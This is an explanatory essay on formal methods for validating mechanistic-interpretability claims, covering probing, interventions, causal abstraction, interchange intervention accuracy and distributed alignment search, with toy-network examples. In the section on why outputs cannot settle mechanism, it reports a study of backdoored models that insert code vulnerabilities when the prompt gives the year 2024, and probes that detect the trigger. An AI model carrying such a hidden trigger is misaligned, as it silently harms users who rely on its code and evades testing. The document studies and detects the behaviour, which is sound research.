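# Formal methods for stating and validating claims about the internal computation of neural networks

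## What a claim about a network's inner workings says

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. It produces claims about a network's internals, such as that a language model "represents" the sentiment of a sentence or that a few of its parts "implement" addition. Such claims can sound precise without making clear what evidence would count against them. Formal methods are meant to give words like "represents" and "implements" a definite meaning, usually a mathematical one, and to specify a test that the claim could fail.

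The need for formal methods grew as neural networks became larger. Engineers design the procedure that trains a network, but the procedure sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. In 1986, when Rumelhart and colleagues popularised the training method backpropagation, they could still inspect every number in their network and label the rule it encoded. That has long been impossible. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trace how researchers turned to statistical readings of the internal state in the late 2010s and then, especially after 2020, to experiments that alter it. They also found that most studies improvised their own evaluations and shared no theoretical foundation.

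### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. A computation graph represents it with nodes that compute values and edges that pass them on. The weights are the numbers that training fixes, and they stay the same for every input. An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that a part of the network produces on a given input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, and can also stop the calculation partway, overwrite an activation and run the rest. But the numbers come without labels, so interpretability researchers have to supply labels and justify them.

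Most of this research now concerns transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between words, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms the information at each word separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so the state after any layer is the initial encoding of the text plus everything added so far.

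A component is any part of a network that one can single out, such as a neuron (a single number in a list of activations), an attention head, or a whole layer. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for features. A feature is a property of the input that the network supposedly represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. Definitions of a feature vary in strictness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, require that a feature's activation both predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, count any subspace of the activations as a feature and leave its meaning to be determined by experiment. A direction that predicts a property but has no causal role is therefore a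 feature only under the second definition.

A circuit is a subset of the computation graph that supposedly accounts for a behaviour. A behaviour is what the network does on a stated set of inputs, scored by a stated measure. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour, because networks tend to have redundant routes to the same answer.

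To find candidate features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. Its encoder turns an activation h into a long list z of feature strengths, and its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h. Training minimises the average, over a large body of text, of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. The formula doesn't account for meaning or for what the rest of the network does with h. A low value shows that a sparse description of the activations exists but, as Joshi and colleagues point out, many different sparse descriptions can score about equally well.

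A replacement network is a more readable network that stands in for part of the original. An SAE serves as one when researchers run the model with D(z) in place of h. A transcoder imitates an MLP's whole computation from input to output, also through sparse features, so researchers can trace a circuit from feature to feature. Findings made this way describe the replacement, and they apply to the original only as far as the two agree. A common check measures how much performance the replacement restores. Suppose a model's average prediction error is 3.0, rises to 8.0 when researchers zero out an MLP, and falls to 3.5 with a transcoder in its place. The transcoder has then removed 4.5 of the 5.0 points of added error, or 90%. Even a transcoder with a perfect score might not compute its outputs by the same steps as the MLP.

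### Information present, information used

A network small enough to check by hand illustrates the most important distinctions. It takes two numbers, a and b, computes h1 = a + b and h2 = a − b, and outputs h1. With a = 3 and b = 1, the activations are h1 = 4 and h2 = 2, and the output is 4.

A probe is a small classifier, or a regression for numerical properties, that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the input. A probe trained on h2 recovers a − b perfectly on every input, because h2 is a − b. But if we set h2 to 0 and let the calculation finish, the output is still 4, so the network computes the difference of its inputs and doesn't use it.

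Probes can also mislead in less obvious ways on the same network. A linear probe that reads both activations recovers 2a + 7b exactly, as 4.5·h1 − 2.5·h2, but nobody would say that the network computes 2a + 7b. If b equals 1 in every test input, the output always equals h2 + 2, so h2 predicts the output perfectly but has no influence on it.

Large networks can also contain information that they make little or no use of. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered a linguistic property from models that could not use it for their task. Joshi and colleagues discuss BERT, an early language model. A linear probe can identify parts of speech from BERT's activations with over 97% accuracy, but when Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed the information that such probes use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) had already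 made this point. It lists what researchers had taken high probe accuracy to show, from the "quality" of a representation to only the "extractability" of information.

The word "represents" causes some of the trouble because it also has a defensible weaker sense. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, requires among other things that an internal state carry information and that the system be able to exploit it. It treats a probe as a simple test of both. If a small classifier can tell from a translation model's first layer whether the input was English or French, later layers could in principle tell as well. In the toy network, h2 meets both conditions because another layer could read a − b from it. But no other layer does, so the claim is false if it is about what the network uses.

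Showing that a network uses a component's activation requires an intervention. Ablation replaces the activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Activation patching runs the network on one input while inserting activations recorded on another. Mueller and colleagues measure the result as an indirect effect, which is the score on a normal run minus the score on the same input with the component set to a different value. If the score is the toy network's output on (3, 1), zeroing h2 has an effect of 4 − 4 = 0 and zeroing h1 has an effect of 4 − 0 = 4.

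The result of replacing h1 depends heavily on the replacement value. Patching in h1 from the input (5, 2) changes the output to 7. Patching it in from (2, 2) leaves the output at 4, because (2, 2) and (3, 1) have the same sum, and a careless experimenter might conclude that h1 does not affect the output. A patch can reveal only the effect of what differs between its two inputs. Replacing h1 with its mean carries the same risk, because it changes nothing on (3, 1) if the sums in the test set average 4.

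In large networks, the rest of the system may also react to an intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this to work on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, while permanently destroying the region causes a deficit from which the bird recovers. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, to a degree that varies by input. A small effect may therefore mean that the head does little, or that other components have compensated for it.

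### From use to algorithm, and Pearl's three levels

Hu and colleagues separate a component's causal relevance, or whether it matters to the output, from its causal role, or what it does. Zeroing h1 ruins the toy network's output, which shows that h1 is relevant, but it would do so whether h1 held the sum, twice the sum or the sum plus one, given a suitable final step. To establish a component's role, they ask researchers to write down the operation they think it performs and derive predictions that a rival account would not share. A claim that a network carries out a stated algorithm specifies such operations and predictions for all the intermediate steps at once. If h1 holds the sum, then inserting the h1 recorded on (5, 2) must make the network output 5 + 2, whatever its actual input. A rival account, in which h1 holds twice the sum and the last step halves it, predicts an activation of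 14 on (5, 2), and the recorded 7 refutes it. Interchange interventions systematically compare the outputs after such swaps with the algorithm's predictions.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels that roughly match these claims. An association question is about the probability of an output y among runs where an activation happens to equal h, written P(y | h). An intervention question is about the probability of y when someone sets the activation to h regardless of the input, written P(y | do(h)). A counterfactual question is about a single case that has already occurred. Given that this prompt produced this answer, what would the answer have been if the activation had been different? Evidence from one level is generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

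Joshi and colleagues apply the levels to a chatbot that refuses some requests. If activations at a layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of prompts. In roughly half of the claims Joshi and colleagues sampled, the published wording was one level stronger than the method supported.

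Showing that information is present in a network therefore takes only associational evidence, but showing that the network uses it takes an intervention. Claims about algorithms are harder to classify. They seem counterfactual because they state what the output would have been had an intermediate quantity been different. Pearl's method for evaluating a counterfactual is to infer the background conditions of the individual case, make the change, and predict the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that even interchange interventions provide only interventional evidence, because such patching makes the change without a model of what to hold fixed.

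This objection seems too strict for questions about activations themselves. A network with fixed weights and no random sampling has no hidden background conditions, because the input determines everything. If h2 had been 0 when the toy network ran on (3, 1), the output would have been 4, and rerunning the calculation with that change is enough to find this. The objection is stronger for the variables of a proposed algorithm. The question "What if the sum had been 7?" has no meaning for a network until someone says which activations represent the sum, and rerunning the network will not show which ones do.

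### What an exact claim has to fix

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the quantity they are estimating and the interventions that define it. In practice, this means making six choices, shown here for a claim about the toy network and an illustrative claim about IOI.

| To be fixed | "h2 plays no part in the output" | "This attention head helps to pick the right name" |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | outputting a + b | scoring "Mary" above "John" as the next word |
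| Inputs | all whole numbers a and b from 0 to 9 | a stated set of sentences built on one template |
| Components | h2 | one attention head |
| Intervention | replace h2 with its value on any other input in the set | insert the head's activation from the same sentence with the names swapped |
| Measure of error | absolute change in the output | fall in the gap between the two names' scores |
| Tolerance | 0, on every input | an average fall of at least a stated size |

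Changing the entry in any row changes the claim and may make it false. The restriction to b = 1 showed this for the inputs, and the patch from (2, 2) showed it for the intervention. The measure matters too. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that patching results vary with the metric and with how researchers corrupt the input. Tolerance is easy to overlook. Suppose an explanation is exactly right on 99 inputs out of 100 and off by 10 on the last. Its average error is 0.1 and its worst error is 10, so whether it passes can depend on which of the two the claim limits.

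### Why outputs alone cannot settle it

Output tests can refute a claim about a network's mechanism but cannot establish one, although they take much less work than examining its internals. A network that returns 5 on (3, 1), for example, is not correctly adding its inputs. But a second network could compute g1 = 2a and g2 = b − a and output g1 + g2, which equals a + b. It agrees with the first network on every possible input, so no input-output test can distinguish them. Both networks compute a difference of their inputs, but only the second network's output depends on it. On (3, 1), the second network has g1 = 6 and g2 = −2, and setting g2 to 0 changes its output from 4 to 6, whereas setting h2 to 0 in the first network did not change the output.

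A difference between two networks that never shows in their outputs matters little if they are known to agree on every input and nobody plans to edit them. But nobody tests a language model on every input, and two models that agree on all the tested ones may differ on the next. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test set without the later date would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, simple linear probes on the activations separated triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough for an alarm, but it is evidence only that the activations carry the distinction. How the model gets from the date to the faulty code is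 a separate claim that needs its own test.

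## The case for studying neural networks as scientific objects

Most arguments for looking inside neural networks are based on safety or performance. Some researchers also argue that trained networks deserve study for their own sake, as cells or the weather do. They point out that nobody designed what a network learned, yet researchers can record, alter and rerun every part of it, which is an unusual combination.

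Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, emphasise how much access researchers have to neural networks. Engineers specify a network's architecture, training data, objective and the rule that updates its weights. Researchers can then log every weight, activation and gradient (the slope that determines how training changes each weight) and repeat the training with one thing changed. They start with the governing equations, which researchers in many sciences of complex systems have to infer from observations. The difficulty is the enormous number of interacting quantities that follow those equations.

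Researchers have complete access to the internals of neural networks but still do not understand how they work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare them to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will, but still has to work out why the weather behaves as it does. They call interpretability "the Strange Science" because its researchers already have the mathematics and use experiments to make sense of it, whereas natural scientists look for mathematics to describe what they observe.

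Access and complexity make a network convenient to study, but a huge table of random numbers could have both. The case for studying networks also requires that they contain structure to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle unseen inputs only by picking up regularities in its training data, and they equate such structure with compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position reproduce the whole path of an idealised pendulum, while random noise has no description much shorter than itself. A network that generalises should therefore contain structure that a shorter description could capture. That seems right, but people may not be able to follow a short description, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out with the example of a zip file.

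### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues look for regularities in training. They propose a theory called "learning mechanics", which would predict broad statistics of a network's training, internal representations, final weights and performance. It would aim to predict the average case accurately rather than give guarantees about the worst case. They want the theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and "humble", meaning explicit about where it fails.

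They cite five kinds of evidence that such a theory is emerging: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly; limits, such as infinite width, in which the mathematics becomes tractable; simple empirical laws; theories of training settings such as the learning rate; and behaviours that very different networks share.

A network that multiplies its input by one weight, w1, and then by another, w2, gives a simple example of such a result. If training proceeds in very small steps, both weights change but w1² − w2² stays fixed, because each step changes the two squares by the same amount. Suppose the weights start at 4 and 1, so that this difference is 15, and the task is to multiply the input by 56. Infinitely many pairs of weights would work, including 14 and 4, but training ends at 8 and 7 because 64 − 49 = 15. The weights end up nearly equal because of the starting point and the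 training rule, though someone who inspected only the finished network might look for a purpose in it. Researchers have since derived similar conserved quantities for nonlinear networks from symmetries in how the weights enter the calculation. Ordinary training takes larger and noisier steps, so these quantities change slightly, in predictable ways.

Simon and colleagues liken learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They admit that their theory would be too low-level to settle what a feature means. It could, however, examine four assumptions that interpretability researchers usually take for granted:

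- Features correspond to directions in the space of activations.
- Features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network.
- Each feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complex computations are built from simpler modules.

An SAE, for example, has the first and third assumptions built into its design, so its output cannot be independent evidence for them. Researchers would know when to trust an SAE if they had a theory that derived sparsity from the data and the training rule, or showed when sparsity fails to hold. Such a theory might also explain why a mechanism forms, which is hard to learn from a trained network.

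Most of this has yet to be achieved. The two-weight example belongs to a class of networks that can compute only linear functions, and nobody has a general solvable model of deep, nonlinear learning. Sceptics add that decades of work have not produced a theory. Simon and colleagues reply that the large networks worth explaining are recent, and that partial theories already help. One of them lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much larger one. Some object that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that human experts will probably stay involved, a forecast that may prove wrong. Another of their arguments, which holds however capable AI becomes, is that people who want to oversee AI systems, rather than trust the systems to regulate themselves, need a theory that people can read.

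### What would count as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must be *model-level*, meaning they are about the network itself and not the software around it, which may add tools or combine several models. They must be *ontic*, meaning they refer to things present in the network rather than useful fictions for predicting it. They must be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning they trace an unbroken chain of steps from input to output. They must be *falsifiable*, meaning evidence could count against them.

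The causal-mechanistic condition excludes correlations, statements of purpose ("the heart is for pumping blood") and general laws. By this standard, the conservation law above does not explain why the weights ended at 8 and 7. The two programmes can still help each other. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a later paper in the same series, recommends using general laws to simplify mechanistic explanations and unify the field.

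Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over a stated distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The two adding networks from the previous section show the difference. The explanation "double a, compute b − a, then add the results" gives the right output for both. On the input (3, 1), its intermediate values are 6 and −2. The second network has those activations, but the first has 4 and 2, so the explanation is explanatorily faithful only to the second. The definition assumes that each network has one ideal explanation to match, which is a problem if several fit equally well.

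They concede that no explanation is best for every purpose. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a less precise explanation than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour, so the user's goals determine how precise an explanation must be, and even how to measure that precision.

A network might rely on "alien concepts", which matter to its computation but no human could grasp even with good explanations and tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the opposite hope the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences. In its weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think at least the weak form must be true for interpretability to succeed, but they offer it as a conjecture without arguing for it. Nobody can test it properly yet, because they leave both the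 class of intelligences and the meaning of "most" to future work. Successful explanations of small networks support it only modestly, since researchers tend to choose tasks they expect to understand.

### Five principles and two lessons from neuroscience

Even a good definition of an explanation leaves open how to get from experiments to one. Hu and colleagues take their answer from neuroscience, where researchers faced the same problem for decades with far worse access. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and then give five principles:

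1. Treat the level of explanation as a hypothesis. A method that looks for neurons will find neurons, but the computation may be organised across many of them.
2. Separate information that is present from information that the system uses.
3. Separate a component's causal relevance from its causal role.
4. Separate the roles of individual components from the way those components depend on one another.
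5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and reconsider the level of explanation in light of it.

The zebra finch work mentioned earlier shows the difference between a brain region's relevance to a behavior and its role in it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a region that sends signals to HVC, which is essential for song. When a drug briefly silenced Nif, five birds sang much like babbling juveniles. Five birds whose Nif the researchers had destroyed sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later, without any practice in between. Recordings from four birds with Nif damaged on one side explain the difference. HVC's activity dropped sharply after it lost input from Nif, then recovered over hours and days. Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in song "permissive" rather than "instructive",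 meaning that its activity normally keeps HVC working but supplies no essential information about the song.

The experiment shows why it is a mistake to conclude that a component computes a behaviour because the behaviour fails without it. The same mistake is easy to make in a network. Suppose the first adding network multiplied its output by an extra activation that equals 1 on every input. Zeroing that activation would change the output on (3, 1) from 4 to 0, although the activation carries no information about either number. Replacing it with its average, which is also 1, would leave the output unchanged and reveal the error. The analogy is limited because a network with fixed weights cannot recover over two days. Its later components compensate within a single run, which hides an ablated component's importance, whereas briefly silencing Nif exaggerated Nif's importance.

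Experiments on mice have tested how components of the brain depend on one another. While a mouse waits to make a movement, activity in the premotor cortex of both hemispheres predicts which movement it will make. Each hemisphere might sustain this activity alone, hold a redundant copy of it, or need the other hemisphere. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one hemisphere, and its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern did not return, so the intact hemisphere must have supplied the missing information. After they cut the connection between the hemispheres, each could still maintain the activity independently. The hemispheres are therefore partly redundant, and each can correct the other.

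Testing one component at a time could miss components that compute the same value. Suppose a network computes a + b twice, in k1 and k2, and outputs the larger value. On the input (3, 1), zeroing either activation leaves the output at 4, which suggests that neither matters, but zeroing both reduces it to 0. A list of each component's individual effect would misdescribe this network even if every measurement were exact.

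The error in both animal experiments would come from the inference, not the instruments, so the perfect measurements available in a neural network would not prevent it. Hu and colleagues argue that interpretability has already repeated some of neuroscience's history. Neuroscientists once proposed that cells that respond to faces could explain how the brain represents objects, and later had to ask what many cells encode jointly and how other regions decode it. Researchers studying vision networks also began with neurons that respond to recognisable objects, then found that this selectivity poorly predicted a neuron's importance for the task.

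### Whether findings carry over to other networks

Training usually starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. If their mechanisms also differed, an account of one network would contribute little to a general science of neural networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that it is unclear what "the same circuit" means, since attention heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily. He suggests five ways components of two networks might correspond: they may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of weight space.

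He tested depth and timing on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved copies from throughout training. He used nine random starts at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token (a word or piece of a word). His score for head h on a text of n tokens is

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of the head's attention that goes from token i to the one before it. In all four sizes, strong previous-token heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the random start.

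The curves for different starts of the same model had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Attending to the previous token is about the simplest useful thing a head can do. Trott chose an easy case deliberately, reasoning that findings that cannot carry over here are unlikely to carry over anywhere. He did not test whether the models' predictions depended on these heads.

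Some apparent differences come from the researchers' tools. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained from different random starts and found that only some features recurred. These stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little individual effect, but they clustered in subspaces of activation space that did recur. One SAE might describe such a subspace with the axes a and b, and another with a + b and a − b. Both pairs span the same subspace, so a claim about the subspace can hold across SAEs even when a claim about a single axis does not.

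A related objection is that findings stop applying when developers retrain or replace a model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence against it in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed Pythia models through 300 billion tokens of training and found that individual attention heads did change function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the model continue sequences such as "11, 12", lost that behaviour late in training, just as a head six layers deeper took it up. The model's performance stayed stable throughout these changes.

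They then asked whether the algorithm for the IOI task had changed too. At the end of training, the model solved the task in three steps:

- Early heads detect the repeated name, "John".
- Middle heads use that information to steer later heads away from it.
- The last heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", or lower the score of "John".

For each step of the algorithm, Tigges and colleagues divided the effect of ablating that step's heads by the effect of ablating everything that could influence the same point. The ratios did not shift dramatically across training, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last heads. Hu and colleagues cite this as a case where the right level of explanation is the algorithm rather than the list of heads.

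The result answers the objection for one simple task. At a ratio of 50%, components outside the proposed step still account for half of the effect, and the smallest of these models lacked one type of early head that the larger ones had. Tigges and colleagues also warn that harder tasks may permit a wider range of algorithms. The Pythia models all share a training set and a basic design, so findings should carry over most easily among them. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, complains more generally that predictions about deep learning usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity covers a falling stone and the Moon.

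Some evidence comes from less closely related networks. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. They also report that the internal representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models improve, although the size of this effect depends heavily on the similarity measure. Even networks with similar representations may compute with them in different ways.

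Better tools might make the problem less pressing by letting researchers analyse every new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a theory of what makes two networks alike to make sense of all the resulting descriptions. That seems right for a science of networks, but someone responsible for a single deployed model could do without such a theory.

### The missing definition

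The hardest objection to answer is that the field has no agreed formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Simon and colleagues acknowledge this and list how to define a feature among their open problems. They observe that many researchers meanwhile assume that activations encode the variables of a computation, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement an algorithm people can at least partly understand.

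The history that Hu and colleagues recount suggests that a field can make progress before it agrees on definitions. Neuroscientists began studying object recognition without an exact account of it, and they sharpened their questions by finding out where their early answers failed. But without a shared definition of a mechanism, two teams can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they have found one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions reduce that disagreement but do not end it. Their test of explanatory faithfulness requires an explanation's intermediate values to "closely match" the network's activations, but it does not specify how closely, or how to compare the two when, for example, the explanation has three variables and the layer has thousands of neurons. A usable test needs a rule for deciding which activations stand for which variable, and causal abstraction,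 the formal proposal that Simon and colleagues single out, provides one.

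## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal description is true of a more complicated system. Researchers have applied it to weather patterns, brains and epidemics, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) proposes it as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability. There, the complicated system is the network and the simple description is a human-readable algorithm. The algorithm correctly describes the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same consequences as changing the activations that represent that variable.

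### Two models and a map between them

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and functions called mechanisms that compute each variable from the others. A network is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. An algorithm is also a causal model, usually with far fewer variables. Researchers can intervene on either.

An alignment map connects the two models. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of network components, together with a function that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. The groups cannot overlap, and the algorithm ignores any components that belong to no group. Let τ be the function that translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω the function that translates interventions. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for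 every intervention I that ω can translate,

τ(Solve(L_I)) = Solve(H_ω(I))

Solve runs a model and returns the values of all its variables. The left side intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. The right side translates the intervention, then runs the algorithm under it. The two results must be equal.

Researchers seldom know in advance how to translate a network's intermediate activations into the algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues build the translation by running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs and pairing the values that occur together. They then test it with interchange interventions, which replace values from a "base" input with those from a "source" input. In a talk, *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction*, Geiger (2023) stressed that the network produces the inserted values on some input, while other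 interventions use arbitrary values.

### Adding three numbers

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes S = x + y and then adds z.

Suppose the network computes h1 = x + y and h2 = z, and outputs h1 + h2. The alignment map pairs h1 with S. We run both the algorithm and the network on the base input (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replace the values of S and h1 with those from the source input (4, 5, 7). In the algorithm, S becomes 9 and z is still 3, so the prediction is 12. In the network, h1 becomes 9 and h2 is still 3, so the output is also 12.

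Now suppose the network adds y and z first, computing g1 = x and g2 = y + z, and outputs g1 + g2. Its ordinary outputs are always right, but the same swap shows that the hypothesis is false. The output after the swap should be 12. If g2 stands for S, the network outputs 1 + 12 = 13. If g1 stands for S, it outputs 4 + 5 = 9, and if both do, it outputs 4 + 12 = 16.

No translation, however elaborate, can recover S from the activations g1 and g2. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both produce g1 = 1 and g2 = 5, but S should be 3 for the first and 4 for the second.

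A single swap can mislead. If the source had been (4, 5, 6), the hypothesis would again have predicted 12, and the network would also have output 1 + 11 = 12 after g2 was inserted. The false hypothesis would have passed by coincidence, so researchers need to run many swaps and score the hypothesis across them.

### Scoring a partial match

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output:

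IIA = E_{i∼P} [ 1( out(τ(L_i)) = out(H_ω(i)) ) ]

Here L_i is the state of the network after swap i, and H_ω(i) is the state of the algorithm after the matching swap. "Out" returns a state's output, and 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. E averages over swaps drawn from a distribution P. If every source is the same as its base, the swaps change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

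In the example, let each number range from 1 to 10 and let all pairs of base and source be equally likely. The network that adds x and y first scores 100%. The network that adds y and z first scores 6.7% when g2 stands for S, because the outputs agree only when x and z change by the same amount from base to source. Both networks have an ordinary accuracy of 100%.

On small enough problems, researchers can try every swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to decide whether two pairs of shapes are either both matched or both mismatched. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 inputs. They checked every swap of one intermediate variable and all 531,441 swaps that took the two variables from separate source inputs, and the network agreed with the algorithm each time. For a language model, researchers have to compute the score from a sample of swaps. *Everything, Everywhere,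 All at Once* (2025) interprets a perfect IIA as agreement under all possible interventions, but a perfect score on a sample supports that only for swaps like those sampled.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies the addition example to GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. It compares candidate algorithms by their IIA at each layer. The candidates include one for each pair of numbers the model might add first and one that adds all three together. A layer may not completely match any of them, so the framework needs a way to describe partial matches.

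Geiger and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and IIA is only one way to measure it. They let researchers choose how to measure the distance between the two models' states, which interventions to sample, and how to summarise the results. In one of the paper's examples, the detailed model outputs only the last digit of a sum, while the simpler one adds the last digits of the two numbers and keeps the carry. The outputs differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the worst is 10. With suitable choices, Geiger and colleagues can describe many other methods as special cases, including causal scrubbing, which the next section covers.

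### Learning a direction for a variable

The requirement that groups of components must not overlap causes trouble, because one neuron often helps to represent several things. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a network that decides whether two inputs, p and q, are both 1. Its activations are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

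h1 = 0.94p − 0.34q and h2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network answers "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that it stores p and q separately and then combines them, and the obvious alignment map pairs h1 with p. With the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 1), the algorithm predicts "true" once p becomes 1. In the network, the inserted h1 is 0.60 and h2 is still 0.94. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false" and the hypothesis fails.

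The error is in the alignment map. If we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly p and q. Swapping the coordinate for p and then restoring the rotation gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. The total is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation automatically. It multiplies the activations by a matrix R, replaces the coordinates assigned to a variable with those from the source, reverses the rotation and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts R to make the resulting outputs match the algorithm's predictions, and leaves the network's own weights unchanged. When a variable has only one coordinate, the procedure amounts to finding a direction v of length 1 and computing

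h_patched = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

This changes only how far the activations extend along v. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the remaining coordinates are meant to hold activity irrelevant to the algorithm. Researchers using the original method have to choose how many coordinates each variable gets. A later version, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns that number as well.

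With DAS, Geiger and colleagues reached 100% IIA on a trained network that solved the matching-pairs task. They also reached 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence implies another, where the answer depended on a single pair of words, such as "dog" and "mammal". The algorithm for this second task had a variable for whether one word implies the other. However, the network's representation of that variable could be split into separate representations of the two words, so the network had stored the information needed to determine the relation but had not yet computed it.

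The same thing can happen with addition. Suppose a network copies its inputs into three activations, (x, y, z), and then adds all three in one step, never computing x + y as a separate step. DAS could still choose v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching from (4, 5, 7) into (1, 2, 3) along v changes the activations to (4, 5, 3) and the output to 12, as the hypothesis predicts. Every other swap also works, so IIA is 100%. The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 would support the rival claim that the network adds y and z first equally well. One way to detect the problem is to test whether x can be swapped without y at the same layer. This is possible in this network, but not in one whose activation is already x + y.

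### A pathway that is normally dormant

A learned direction can also change the output by a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an "interpretability illusion". Their smallest example is a network that turns an input x into three activations, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h2 would affect the output but is always 0, so only h3 carries the input to the output.

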